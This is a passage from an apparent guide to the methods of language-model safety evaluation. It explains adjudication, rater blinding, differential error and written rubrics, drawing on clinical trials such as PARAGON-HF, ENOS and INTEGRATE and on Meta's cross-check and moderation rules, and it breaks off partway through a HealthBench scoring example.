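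The estimated drug effects mostly changed little. Across the trials, the committee's labels and the site doctors' labels gave closely related estimates for deaths from cardiovascular causes (R² = 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match). The match was weaker for heart failure hospitalisations (0.57), with a wide uncertainty range of 0.10 to 0.83. The site doctors' labels gave more precise estimates for hospitalisations because they included more events.

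This stability is weaker evidence of the site doctors' accuracy than it looks, because six of the seven trials did not show that the drug worked better than its comparison. If a drug has no effect, random labelling errors don't bias the comparison, and removing them won't reveal a difference. POINT is more informative because its treatment did have an effect.

The PARAGON-HF trial narrowly missed statistical significance with the committee's labels, but its result was nominally positive with the site doctors' labels. It was also positive when experts reviewed the events again under less strict criteria. Nearly 92% of the rejections in this trial were due to missing paperwork. The committee applied its charter correctly, but doing so may have changed the conclusion about the drug.

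### Questions that call for more judgement

Committees and site doctors disagree more about what caused an event than about its diagnosis. In the ENOS stroke trial, site doctors and adjudicators rated how likely the treatment was to have caused each serious adverse event, on a five-level scale from "definitely not" to "definitely". They chose the same level for 808 of 1,452 events (56%, weighted kappa 0.31). They agreed on the diagnosis for 88% of events (kappa 0.85).

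Godolphin and colleagues also merged the five levels into two, separating "probably" and "definitely" from the rest. This raised agreement to 99% and kappa to 0.54. Agreement was that high mostly because doctors and adjudicators rarely blamed the treatment. Doctors blamed it for 27 events and adjudicators for 17, but both blamed it for only 12 of the same events. Evaluators who ask whether a model's advice caused a user's injury should expect similar difficulty.

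Adjudication left ENOS's main safety conclusion intact, but it moved events between diagnoses. The unblinded site doctors recorded a second stroke in 57 patients with the skin patch and 32 without it, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.007). The adjudicators recorded 47 and 35 (p = 0.17). For strokes that spread after the patient entered the trial, adjudication widened the difference, from 50 versus 37 (p = 0.15) to 59 versus 37 (p = 0.021). Godolphin and colleagues urge caution because the numbers are small and they ran many tests. Still, the result matters for evaluators who report separate scores for different types of harm, because those scores can change substantially even when the total is stable.

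### A stable comparison and a different rate

The trial evidence is mostly about comparisons between groups. If a committee rejects the same share of events in both groups, the ratio between them stays the same. Many evaluations of language models also report an absolute rate, such as the percentage of harmful answers, and adjudication can change that rate a great deal.

Suppose raters flag 6% of one model's answers and 9% of another's as harmful, and a committee then rejects a third of the flags for each model. The rates fall to 4% and 6%. The gap shrinks from three percentage points to two, but the second model's rate is still one and a half times the first's, so adjudication doesn't change which model looks safer. It can still change a release decision. If the developer releases only models with no more than 5% harmful answers, the first model fails before adjudication and passes after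 it.

Shifts of this size happened in ALTITUDE, where site doctors' reports imply that 7.9% of patients were hospitalized with heart failure and the committee's verdicts imply 4.9%. An evaluator whose limit was 5% would find the rate too high by the first figure and acceptable by the second, even though adjudication rarely changes a trial's result.

Evaluators can deal with this by publishing the rate before and after adjudication. If the two fall on opposite sides of the limit, readers should know that the decision to release the model depends on the adjudicators. Evaluators also need to keep the procedure the same across model versions. Otherwise a stricter committee could make a new version look safer than the old one when its answers are no better.

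### Appeals and Meta's cross-check

In content moderation, appeals are the most common form of adjudication. The share of appeals that succeed depends on who appeals, so it is not an error rate, as the figures from TikTok and the European Commission illustrate.

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and its appeal reviewers never make mistakes. If 40% of the people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and 5% of the others do, the platform receives 85 appeals and upholds 40 of them, or 47%. If the first rate is only 10% and the second is still 5%, it receives 55 appeals and upholds 10, or 18%, even though 10% of the removals were wrong in both cases.

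The same problem would arise if model developers could dispute labels. For example, two identical models might each have 59 of 1,000 answers flagged as harmful, 19 of them wrongly. If one developer challenges every flag before an adjudicator who makes no mistakes, and the other challenges none, the first model's reported rate falls to 4.0% while the second's stays at 5.9%. The true rate for both is 5%, because each model also gave 10 harmful answers that the rater missed and that no developer would point out.

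Meta's cross-check system also gives some posts extra review after a person or software has judged that they break the rules, but before Meta enforces the decision. Some posts qualify because their author is on a list of politicians, news organisations, business partners and other prominent users. The list held about 660,000 users and entities in October 2021, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. Other posts qualify because software ranks the decision as likely to be wrong or as a serious mistake if it is wrong.

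The most detailed outside account is the *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* (2022) by the Oversight Board, which Meta created to hear appeals against its moderation decisions. When a post came from someone on the cross-check list, review ended as soon as any reviewer found that it didn't break the rules. Meta could remove the post only after at least three findings against it in a row, and some posts went through five. Posts stayed up during review, for more than five days on average and in one case for 222 days.

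This rule has the same weakness as rereading only flagged answers. If raters with the running example's error rates applied it to the 1,000 answers, requiring three findings of harm in a row would leave about 26 of the 50 harmful answers labelled harmful, and requiring five would leave about 16. False alarms would nearly disappear. Cross-check's later reviewers had more expertise than the first, so it may have missed fewer violations than these figures suggest, but each extra review still gave a rule-breaking post another chance to stay up. Meta accepted this trade-off, telling the Oversight Board that preventing mistaken removals was generally more important than keeping people from seeing posts that broke the rules.

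Meta judged cross-check by its overturn rate, the share of reviewed posts that reviewers decided to leave alone. For users on the list, the rate ranged from 30% to 90% over about a year. For posts that software selected, it was about 80% in February 2022 and about 70% that spring. These figures can't be error rates for ordinary moderation, because the software was designed to select likely mistakes. They may not measure mistakes within cross-check either. The most senior reviewers could apply exceptions that ordinary moderators could not, such as for newsworthy posts, so the two groups may have reached different decisions because they followed different rules. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check's final decisions were more accurate than those of ordinary moderation.

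Meta says that in ordinary human review, it sends some posts back for more reviews until a majority of reviewers agree, and that it asks for more reviews when a post is spreading quickly or could do serious harm.

The Oversight Board resembles a standing committee, but it cannot supply an error rate either, because it sees only cases brought to it. When it wrote its opinion, around a third of the posts in cross-check could not reach it. Its cases are more useful for finding errors that reviewers agree on. In one, several human reviewers in succession wrongly decided against an Indigenous artist's post that opposed hatred, and more votes from reviewers with the same training might never have exposed the mistake. According to the Board, Meta recognises such mistakes only after the Board raises them.

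### Adjudication in recent model evaluations

*TAF-MED* (2026) closely follows the pattern of an endpoint committee. It tests whether language models keep refusing unsafe medication advice after a user says they plan to treat themselves. Two physicians each labelled the same 400 conversations, 50 chosen at random from each of eight models. They used a written rubric and didn't know which model had produced a conversation or how an automated grader or the other physician had labelled it. Each saw the conversations in a different order. They then met to settle their disagreements using rules the researchers had set in advance.

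The physicians made the final decisions, while the researchers kept the records and helped them apply the rubric. This help could make the researchers another dominant voice in the discussion, since they know the rubric best and may have expectations about the results. A trial committee usually has its own chair for this role.

*Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) avoids the risk by not having its experts meet. Three experts in language model safety label every response separately, and the majority label becomes the reference. The evaluators can use the three sets of labels to estimate error rates under the assumptions described earlier, but the experts can't correct a misreading through discussion.

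Adjudicators sometimes see more than the raters' labels. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people rechecked labels in datasets used to test whether models can detect made-up claims. They worked separately at first, but each could see the dataset's original label and two language models' reasons for their own labels. If the two people still disagreed after a discussion, the final label was the majority of five: the original, the two models' and their own two. When there are only two possible labels, the two people's votes cancel out, so if the models agree, their label wins whatever the original was.

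*Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) uses AI for more of the work. Three language models labelled 32,000 items, and an AI system adjudicated the 6,438 with the most serious disagreements using a fixed rubric. To check the results, two people independently labelled 400 records, and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers deliberately included many borderline records, which is a good way to look for weaknesses in a rubric. However, errors are probably more common in such a sample than in the full set, so the audit, like appeals, cannot directly supply an overall error rate.

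The information adjudicators receive also affects their verdicts. In REVASCAT, a stroke trial in the review by Godolphin and colleagues, adjudicators used recorded interviews to rate patients' disability. They agreed with the site assessors on 63% of patients when they had only a phone recording and on 87% when they had video. Giving adjudicators a model's final answer without the conversation that led to it may create disagreements in the same way.

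### One trusted expert or a committee

Some practitioners think most teams should do without adjudication. In *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (hamel.dev, 2025), Hamel Husain, who teaches developers how to evaluate language models, recommends that small and medium-sized companies appoint one expert as a "benevolent dictator", such as a psychologist for a mental health chatbot or a lawyer for a tool that analyses contracts. Others can offer advice, but the expert decides. In his view, this prevents conflicts over labels and the paralysis that comes with too many opinions. He adds that if a team seems to need five experts to judge one conversation, its product's scope may be too broad. He makes an exception for large organisations and those that work across several fields or cultures, which may need more raters and should then measure agreement between them.

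Relying on a single expert removes the disagreement but not the uncertainty behind it. In the opening example, the choice between the pharmacist and the liver specialist would decide whether the model passes, and readers of the results would not know that the other expert would have reached the opposite conclusion.

Husain could answer that somebody has to choose the standard, and that a committee of pharmacists and specialists might just compromise. A developer fixing a product every week also needs quick, consistent labels more than a precise estimate of harm. The trial evidence gives him some support, since expensive committees have rarely changed which treatment was judged better.

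Which approach makes fewer mistakes depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose the expert catches 95% of harmful answers, including disguised ones, and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The table compares this expert with the ordinary raters from the running example. The last column shows the results if 20 harmful answers look harmless to every ordinary rater.

| Who decides | Answers the expert reads | Wrong labels if errors are independent | Wrong labels if 20 answers fool ordinary raters |
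| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One ordinary rater | 0 | 29 | 45 |
| Two ordinary raters, a third on disagreements | 0 | 6.3 | 24.2 |
| Two ordinary raters, the expert on disagreements | About 50 | 3.6 | 22.4 |
| The expert alone | 1,000 | 12 | 12 |

Three ordinary raters do better than one very good expert if their mistakes are random, because they catch each other's errors, but much worse if they share a blind spot. Asking the expert to rule only on disagreements is the most accurate arrangement when mistakes are random, and it needs about a twentieth of the expert's time. It fails when the raters share a blind spot, because they agree on the wrong label and the expert never sees those answers.

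Husain's advice is sensible for a small team improving its own product, provided the expert sometimes relabels old answers to check for consistency. It is not enough for a published safety score or a decision to release a model, because other people then have to rely on the expert's judgement without being able to test it. In these cases, the expert could settle disagreements and also reread a random sample of the answers on which the ordinary raters agreed. A second expert from a different background could then label part of that sample, so that readers can see how much the score depends on the choice of expert.

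## Blinding raters to where an item came from

Most calculations so far assume that a rater makes mistakes at the same rate whichever model wrote the answer. Mistakes made at equal rates shrink a true difference between two models but do not create one. Differential error is rater error whose rate differs between the groups being compared, and it can make two equally harmful models look different.

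Suppose two models each give 50 harmful answers out of 1,000. The second model writes so smoothly that raters catch only 60% of its harmful answers instead of 80%.

| | First model | Second model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truly harmful answers | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful answers that a rater catches | 40 | 30 |
| Harmless answers that a rater flags | 19 | 19 |
| Share reported as harmful | 5.9% | 4.9% |

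The evaluators report a difference of one percentage point between two equally harmful models. Collecting more answers makes the problem worse. With 1,000 answers per model, a one-point gap could easily arise by chance, so careful evaluators wouldn't conclude that the models differ. With about 8,000 per model, they would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

Differential error can also reverse a ranking. If 6% of the second model's answers were harmful, raters would flag about 5.5% of them, and the model would still look safer than the first. Its true rate would have to exceed 6.7% before the labels showed it to be worse. The correction for known error rates works only if the evaluators know the raters' error rates for each model separately. In the original example, it gives 5% for the second model with the correct sensitivity of 60%, but 3.7% with the first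 model's 80%.

Prejudice can have a similar effect. A rater who distrusts the company behind a model might flag 3% of its harmless answers instead of 2%, which would raise the reported share of harmful answers from 5.9% to 6.9%.

Hiding which company's model wrote an output would keep a rater's distrust of that company from affecting the labels. Smooth writing could still affect them, because the rater has to read the output.

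### What evaluators can hide

Blinding can mean withholding any of four things from raters.

| Hidden from the rater | What can happen if the rater sees it |
| --- | --- |
| The source of the item | The rater is more lenient towards a favoured company's model |
| Other raters' labels | The rater copies them, so agreement rises and the second reading adds little |
| The hypothesis | The rater knows that the new version should be safer and gives its borderline answers the benefit of the doubt |
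| An automated score | The rater accepts the software's verdict, including its mistakes |

Evaluators can hide some information from raters while revealing other information. For example, two people who rechecked datasets for detecting made-up claims at first couldn't see each other's labels, but could see the labels they were checking.

Replacing model names with "A" and "B" only partly blinds raters. If they read all of A's answers and then all of B's, an early impression of A can affect all their later ratings, and a rater who knows the hypothesis may guess which one is the new version. Shuffling the answers and omitting the letters avoids both problems.

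People other than raters can also introduce bias. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* (Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues, 2021) lists 11 groups whom a trial's organisers might blind, including the statisticians and the people who write up the results. In an evaluation, the person who decides which broken or incomplete answers to drop can favour a model as easily as a rater can.

Vague descriptions of blinding are a known problem in medicine. Monaghan and colleagues cite a survey in which researchers gave 15 different working definitions of "double-blind" and typically believed theirs was the most common. Under the CONSORT guidelines for reporting trials, researchers should therefore drop the term and state who was blinded and what information was kept from them. Evaluators could report these details in a sentence or two.

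Blinding should not remove information that raters need. The paracetamol answer is dangerous only because the man had been drinking, so a rater who sees the answer without the question can't judge it.

### Trials with blinded and unblinded assessors

The most direct way to measure the effect of blinding is to have blinded and unblinded people assess the same patients. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 trials that did this, with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed or how severe a patient's angina was.

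Like Cochrane, they calculated a ratio of odds ratios for each trial. A ratio below 1 meant that the unblinded assessors made the new treatment look better. The average was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). Suppose that 40% of patients fail to recover whether or not they are treated. Unblinded assessors with this average bias would report failure in 40% of the untreated patients but only about 30% of the treated ones.

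The counts of treatment failures show how the bias arose.

| | Failures, blinded assessors | Failures, unblinded assessors | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New treatment | 649 | 421 | 35% |
| Control group | 686 | 563 | 18% |

The unblinded assessors were more optimistic about all patients, but much more so about those who received the new treatment. An evaluator who checked only for unfair harshness towards the older treatment would have missed this bias.

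Agreement between the two sets of assessors would not have revealed the bias either. They agreed on 78% of patients in the median trial, and many of their disagreements cancelled out. Hróbjartsson and colleagues calculated that changing the unblinded labels for a median of 3% of patients would remove the bias. In one multiple sclerosis trial, the figure was two patients out of 140. Similarly, the false gap between the two models in the table at the start of this section comes from 10 labels in 1,000.

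The same research group ran similar comparisons for two other types of outcome. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) reports them alongside the first. On rating scales, unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely patients' scores vary). For outcomes measured as the time until an event, the ratio of hazard ratios was 0.73. All three results concern subjective outcomes.

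### Why other comparisons found almost nothing

Most research on blinding compares different trials of the same treatment, some with blinded assessors and some without. When Page and colleagues pooled four such studies, the ratio of odds ratios was 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13), which suggests blinding made no difference on average.

One explanation is that these studies mixed subjective outcomes with objective ones, such as death, which assessors can hardly misjudge. Mixing them would dilute the effect, but probably not enough to explain the result. If a quarter of the trials had a bias of 0.64 and the rest had none, the average would be about 0.89, which is just outside the interval.

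The MetaBLIND project, reported in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), covered 1,153 trials and used 397 of them to test whether blinding assessors matters when the outcome is subjective. The ratio was again 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18). Dilution by objective outcomes can't explain this result, because the analysis included only subjective ones. The ratio was 0.94 for the least subjective of these outcomes and 1.10 for the most subjective, the opposite of the expected pattern, although the intervals were wide.

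Comparisons between trials have other weaknesses. Trials with blinded assessors may differ from the others in many ways. Researchers may take more care to blind assessors where they expect bias, so the unblinded trials may be mostly those with a low risk of it. Published reports often don't make clear who was blinded, so some trials end up in the wrong group. Differences in general quality are less likely to hide the effect of blinding. Moustgaard and colleagues point out that trials without blinding tend to have other flaws too, which should make the effect look larger.

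The direction of the bias may also vary, because assessors usually but not always hope that the new treatment works. One of the 21 trials compared tablet and intravenous forms of a drug, and its unblinded assessors strongly favoured the older, intravenous form. If half of all assessors exaggerated a treatment's benefit and the other half understated it by the same factor, the average ratio would be 1 even though every trial was biased. Results would then vary more among unblinded trials than among blinded ones, but MetaBLIND had too little data to tell whether they do.

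In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) reviewed 47 studies, including MetaBLIND. For yes-or-no outcomes, they obtained three estimates of the effect of not blinding assessors.

| Comparison | Studies | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) | Certainty, as the reviewers rated it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same patients, both kinds of assessor | 3 | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) | Moderate |
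| Different trials | 12 | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) | Low |
| Different trials, adjusted for other flaws | 1 | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22) | Very low |

The adjusted estimate comes from the same number of trials as MetaBLIND's analysis of assessors, so it is probably not separate evidence. The estimate from the same patients is the most trustworthy, and it suggests a much smaller bias than the ratio of 0.64 does. With a ratio of 0.86, a useless treatment would appear to cut failures from 40% to about 36%.

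Trials that use both blinded and unblinded assessors may not be typical, since researchers may choose this design because they suspect bias. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using the average bias they found to correct other results, because the size and direction of bias in any one trial are unpredictable.

This unpredictability is a reason for evaluators to blind raters even if the average effect is close to zero. A developer comparing two models runs one evaluation, and an opposite bias among someone else's raters does not correct its results.

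Cochrane's finding that endpoint committees made no average difference to treatment effects doesn't contradict the 0.64, because the site doctors were already blinded in 35 of Cochrane's 47 trials. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which a committee reviewed unblinded doctors' decisions, since those committees often know the first verdict or see only the events that the doctors reported. Having a blinded person check an unblinded rater's labels is not a substitute for having a blinded person label the items afresh.

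### Reading tumour scans in INTEGRATE

The INTEGRATE trial shows how blinding can fail and what a second reading can detect. It compared regorafenib with a placebo in people with advanced stomach or oesophageal cancer. The main endpoint was how long patients lived without their cancer getting worse. Doctors at the trial sites judged this largely from scans.

The regorafenib trial was double-blind, but the drug can cause a rash, so doctors could sometimes guess who was taking it. Once a patient's cancer had progressed, the doctor could ask which treatment the patient had received, and patients on placebo could switch to regorafenib. A doctor who suspected that a patient was on placebo might therefore declare progression early to let them switch.

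In *Value of central review of RECIST v1.1 outcomes in the AGITG INTEGRATE* (Sjoquist, Martin and colleagues, 2022), a blinded central team checked the progression dates of all 147 eligible patients and disagreed with the sites about eight of them. The hazard ratio was 0.39 with the sites' original dates and 0.40 after central review, so the drug looked equally effective.

This is reassuring but not conclusive, because for most patients the central team read reports and tumour measurements from the sites instead of the scans. If a doctor's suspicions had influenced the paperwork, the reviewers could have missed it. Independent radiologists read the scans of only 20 patients and ended up agreeing with the sites on 18. An evaluation would have the same weakness if a blinded adjudicator read a colleague's summary of a long model transcript and the colleague knew which model had produced it.

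Sjoquist and colleagues also simulated trials of 150 patients to see how much error would matter. To simulate differential error, they recorded progression four weeks late for some patients on the drug and four weeks early for the same proportion on placebo.

| Patients with a wrong date | Average hazard ratio if the true value is 0.75 | Average hazard ratio if the true value is 0.60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
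| None | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.49 |

Errors in 20% of patients made a modestly effective drug look as good as a considerably better one. Errors that moved the dates in random directions did less damage. At the same rate, they reduced the chance of detecting a true hazard ratio of 0.60 from 84% to 76%.

INTEGRATE could have tolerated many errors because the drug's measured effect was so large. But successive versions of a language model may differ by only a percentage point or two, so a few biased labels can change the result.

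### How often trials leave assessors unblinded

*Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* (Kahan, Rehal and Cro, 2015) examined trials published in four leading medical journals in 2010. In 125 of these trials, some of the people involved knew which treatments patients received, and someone had to assess the main outcome. Only 26% of the 125 reported that the assessor was blinded, and 51% did not report whether the assessor was blinded.

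Whether assessors were blinded depended more on who they were than on what they assessed. Independent assessors, who had no other contact with the patients, were blinded in 71% of cases, compared with 24% for doctors and carers. Open trials used independent assessors about as often as double-blind trials did (17% and 18%), although open trials needed them more.

More recent practice may be better, at least in some fields. In the review *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, 44 of 52 trials (85%) reported blinded assessors, including all 18 that relied on an assessor's ratings. However, five of those 18 didn't explain how they kept the assessors blinded.

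Blinding is usually easier in a model evaluation than in a clinical trial, because a rater needs only the text, while a doctor has to talk to the patient, who may mention the treatment. Evaluators therefore have less justification for showing raters the model's name than most trial organisers have for failing to blind doctors.

### Moderators who know whose post it is

In content moderation, the author's identity can affect the outcome by design. Meta's cross-check system required at least three findings of a violation in a row before Meta could remove a post by a listed user. Suppose listed and ordinary users both break the rules in 5% of their posts, and every reviewer has the running example's error rates. A single reviewer would find violations in 5.9% of ordinary users' posts, while the three-finding rule would confirm them in only 2.6% of listed users' posts. Anyone who compared the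 two groups by these decisions would wrongly conclude that the prominent users on the list break the rules less often, even if no reviewer had favoured them.

A platform can't hide everything about an account from reviewers, because they may need the profile or the earlier conversation to tell whether a slur is an attack or is being quoted by its target to report abuse. The author's follower count seldom changes what a post means. It does change how much harm the post can do, which is a good reason to review the post sooner or more often, but not to label it differently.

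Platforms could measure how details such as follower count affect labels by showing the count to a random half of reviewers, hiding it from the rest and comparing the two groups' labels on the same posts. Yang, Smart and Theron proposed much the same test for the effect of seeing earlier reviewers' decisions.

### When the writing gives the model away

Removing a model's name doesn't blind a rater who recognises its style. Regular users may know a model by its headings, stock phrases, answer length or way of declining requests, much as a rash revealed which patients were taking regorafenib. Evaluators should at least search the answers for places where a model names itself or its developer.

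Style can affect labels even when the rater doesn't know who wrote the text. A long answer may look thorough, tidy formatting may look professional, and a confident tone may make a wrong dose sound right. This is how the smoothly written harmful answers in the example at the start of this section went unnoticed, and blinding can't prevent it.

One way to check whether blinding worked is to ask raters to guess each item's source. In a trial described in *Telehealth in Informal Caregivers of Stroke Survivors*, researchers asked assessors to guess each participant's group. The guesses were associated with the true groups, possibly because participants had accidentally given hints.

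Raters' guesses about where an item came from are hard to interpret as a test of blinding. Monaghan and colleagues explain that people in trials tend to guess from how well the treatment seems to be working, so they may guess correctly because the drug works, even if blinding hasn't failed. Likewise, a rater who thinks one model is better will guess that the better answers came from it, and will often be right if it really is better. CONSORT no longer recommends testing blinding in trials by asking for guesses, partly because they are hard to interpret.

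Evaluators can check whether style reveals an answer's source by asking people other than the raters to guess which model wrote ordinary, harmless answers, where safety offers no clue. If they correctly identify which of two models wrote 120 of 200 answers, their success rate is 60% (95% confidence interval 53% to 67%), which is better than chance, so style reveals something about the source. The raters' labels may still be unbiased, because someone can recognise a model and judge it fairly.

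A more direct test is to label the same answers with and without the model's name. If seeing the name lowered raters' sensitivity from 80% to 60%, evaluators using an ordinary set with 5% harmful answers would need to label about 4,600 answers both ways for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Because blinded checks on a subsample usually have too little data to detect the bias, Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using them to show that unblinded assessments are sound.

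The test becomes practical if the evaluators already have about 85 answers that specialists have confirmed as harmful. They would need a separate set of harmless answers to see whether the name also changes the false-positive rate. To separate the effect of the name from the effect of the style, they could attach names at random, so that some raters see an answer under its true author's name and others under a rival's. They should tell the raters about the deception afterwards.

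### Rewriting answers in one style

Evaluators could also have a person or a language model rewrite every answer in the same plain style before the raters see it. If this worked perfectly in the example of the two equally harmful models, raters might catch 70% of the harmful answers from each, and both models would score 5.4%. The labels would still contain errors, but they would no longer favour the model with the smoother prose.

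Rewriting can change what an answer says. A shortened answer may lose the warning that made it safe, or a vague dose may become a precise one. If such changes affect one model more than another, the evaluators have reintroduced differential error. Suppose one model tends to put its warnings in long asides, so the rewriter drops an essential warning from 1% of its harmless answers. This creates about 10 new harmful answers and raises the model's score from 5.4% to 6.0%.

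Rewriting answers to hide which model wrote them can remove differences in style that evaluators may want to measure. Users will read the original answer, and one that states a dangerous dose with complete confidence may do more harm than one that hedges. It is therefore better to base the main score on the original answers and use the rewritten ones as a second test. If the models rank differently after rewriting, someone should compare both versions of any answer whose label changed.

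### Human-written answers and raters' strictness

Mixing human-written answers in with the model's can show how strict the raters are. Suppose experienced programmers reject 60% of the code changes a model proposes, but also reject 30% of changes that human programmers wrote and the project had already accepted. Without the human-written changes, a reader couldn't tell how much of the 60% was due to the model and how much to strict reviewers.

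The method can also reveal a shift in raters' standards. Evaluators could have pharmacists write 200 answers, have specialists confirm that they are harmless, and add the same 200 to every test. If raters flag four of them one month and ten the next, they have probably become stricter, although chance could also produce a change of that size.

However, two hundred answers are too few to correct a score because the false-positive rate estimated from them is too uncertain, as in the earlier example of correcting for known error rates.

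The comparison also depends on raters treating both kinds of text alike. If the pharmacists write two short sentences and the model writes five paragraphs with headings, raters will soon be able to tell them apart. How strictly they grade the pharmacists may then be a poor guide to how strictly they grade the model. Evaluators can ask the pharmacists to follow the same instructions on length and format, but this makes the answers less typical of what pharmacists normally write.

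Telling raters that a text is machine-written can change their standards even if they don't know which model wrote it. Suppose it makes them suspicious, and they flag 4% of harmless answers instead of 2%. The measured rate of harmful answers for each of two equally harmful models then rises from 5.9% to 7.8%. The comparison between the models is still fair, but both are more likely to fail a fixed limit on harmful answers. Both will also look worse than equally harmful human writers if the raters know which answers came from people. Raters who trust machines too readily would produce the opposite error.

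Whether to tell raters that a machine wrote the text depends on what the evaluators want to learn. For a comparison with human professionals, raters should not know which answers a machine wrote. If the evaluators want to know how people respond to a chatbot's advice, hiding the chatbot would make the test less realistic, because users know they are talking to one. The evaluators can still hide which company made it.

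## Written rubrics and published definitions

Blinded raters can still disagree because they apply different standards, as the pharmacist and the liver specialist did. Evaluators write a rubric so that everyone applies the same standard. The instruction "Label an answer harmful if it could injure a reader who followed it" alone would not have settled the dispute over the paracetamol answer, because it doesn't specify which reader to imagine. A usable rubric has to specify at least the four things in this table.

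| What the rubric fixes | Example for a test of medication advice |
| --- | --- |
| Categories | "Harmful" if following the answer could injure someone in the situation the user describes, otherwise "harmless" |
| Evidence that counts | The user's whole message, the model's answer and current prescribing guidance |
| Borderline cases | A dose that suits most adults is harmful if the user has mentioned something that makes it unsafe |
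| Missing information | If the user gives no age or medical history, assume a healthy adult |

The rule about missing information is easy to forget and can change the score a lot. Suppose another 30 of the 1,000 answers in the running example are safe for an adult but dangerous for a child, and the users didn't give their age. If raters assume the user is a healthy adult, 5% of the answers are harmful, but if they assume the most vulnerable person who might plausibly ask, 8% are. Without a rule, each rater makes their own assumption, so the score depends on who is rating.

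### A heart failure admission and a hateful post

Trial organisers can take many of their definitions from a standard set that researchers developed with the FDA, which Hicks, Mahaffey and colleagues published in 2018. Under this standard, a hospital stay counts as a heart failure hospitalisation only if it meets five conditions:

1. The hospital admits the patient with heart failure as the primary diagnosis.
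2. The stay lasts at least 24 hours.
3. The patient has new or worsening symptoms, such as breathlessness or fatigue.
4. The record contains objective evidence. This means two findings from a physical examination, such as swollen legs and crackling lungs, or one such finding and one test result, such as an X-ray showing congestion.
5. Doctors start or step up treatment specifically for heart failure, for instance with drugs that remove fluid.

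The definition also covers borderline cases and gaps in the record. One test measures hormones that rise when the heart is under strain. If a patient's level is always high, only a significant rise above that level counts. If the hospital didn't record the times of admission and discharge, a change of calendar date can replace the 24 hours. Other gaps are harder to fill, and strict requirements can exclude real events, as the PARAGON-HF trial showed.

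Moderation rules also break a vague idea into parts. In a progress report on its civil rights audit, Facebook (2019) defined hate speech as a direct attack on people based on protected characteristics, including race, religion, sexual orientation, gender identity and serious disease. It defined an attack as violent or dehumanising speech, a statement of inferiority, an expression of contempt or disgust, or a call for exclusion or segregation. It sorted attacks into three tiers by severity.

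An endpoint committee can check most of the heart failure conditions against a patient's record, and the definition states how many findings are enough. A moderator deciding whether a sentence expresses contempt has to use judgment, because counting findings can't settle the question. Facebook's auditors, led by the civil rights leader Laura Murphy, found several problems with the wording of its rules. They recommended removing the exception for humour because Facebook hadn't defined it clearly and reviewers couldn't apply it consistently. The rule on national origin focused on countries, so it might not cover an attack on people from Central America.

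Some users post a hateful image with a caption that condemns it, but Facebook's review tool didn't always show the caption next to the image. Facebook found that this made reviewers more likely to overlook the context and remove the post by mistake. It promised to change the display, add a prompt about condemnation and revise reviewer training.

Facebook's reviewers could not depart from a rule's wording, even if a post clearly fell within its spirit. They could only refer such posts to more senior staff. Facebook wanted different reviewers to reach the same decision on the same post. The auditors thought this goal and the enormous volume of posts led to "a blunter set of policies".

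### The guidance behind the public rules

Facebook (2021) told the Oversight Board that its reviewers had detailed guidelines, definitions and examples in their review tool, in addition to the public Community Standards. The additional material was meant to reduce the role of personal interpretation.

The company had lost one piece of this internal guidance, from 2017. This emerged in a case about a post that Facebook had wrongly removed under its policy on dangerous organisations. The Board told Facebook to restore the guidance and to make clear that users may discuss alleged human rights abuses against members of such organisations. Facebook agreed and began checking whether it had lost anything else.

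If no reviewer has seen an instruction, all of them may make the same mistake, and measuring their agreement won't reveal it. An outsider reading the public rules couldn't have noticed the gap either. Facebook said the loss had not affected its software, because the software learns from the questions reviewers answer while judging a post, and the lost guidance was not among them. But a reviewer who doesn't know about an exception may answer those questions differently, and the software would then learn from the wrong answers.

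The rubric in a published paper may be one page long, even though the raters also relied on a training session and dozens of answers to their questions. Evaluators who want others to understand their labels should record these answers with dates, and recheck earlier labels whenever an answer changes the standard.

### Asking the questions before the verdict

In 2019, Facebook's reviewers first decided whether to remove a post and then answered questions about the reasons. The company was testing the reverse order for hate speech. One argument for asking the questions first is that reviewers who have already decided may choose answers that justify their decision.

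Reviewers told Facebook that the new order was easier and made the policy less burdensome to apply. Their feedback is not evidence that accuracy improved, and Facebook promised to adopt the change only if accuracy improved substantially. By August 2021, its reviewers were following a series of questions to reach a decision, but the company didn't say whether this resulted from the trial.

In a test of medication advice, raters could answer two questions before giving a verdict: "Has the user mentioned anything that affects the safe dose?" and "Does the answer take it into account?" The pharmacist would then have had to consider the man's drinking. Evaluators can test the effect by randomly assigning raters to answer the questions either before or after the verdict. If answering them first raised sensitivity from 80% to 90%, evaluators would need about 200 readings of confirmed harmful answers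 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

### Physicians' criteria in HealthBench

HealthBench, a test of health advice that OpenAI released in 2025, scores each answer against a list of criteria instead of using a single verdict. Physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation and assigned each criterion between −10 and +10 points. A grader, usually a language model, marks every criterion as met or not met. The score is the total points for the criteria met, divided by the highest possible total.

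Suppose the criteria for the paracetamol question are:

- The answer warns that heavy drinking can lower the safe limit (+8).
- The answer explains how to space the doses (+4).
- The answer presents 4 grams a day as safe for this man (−9).

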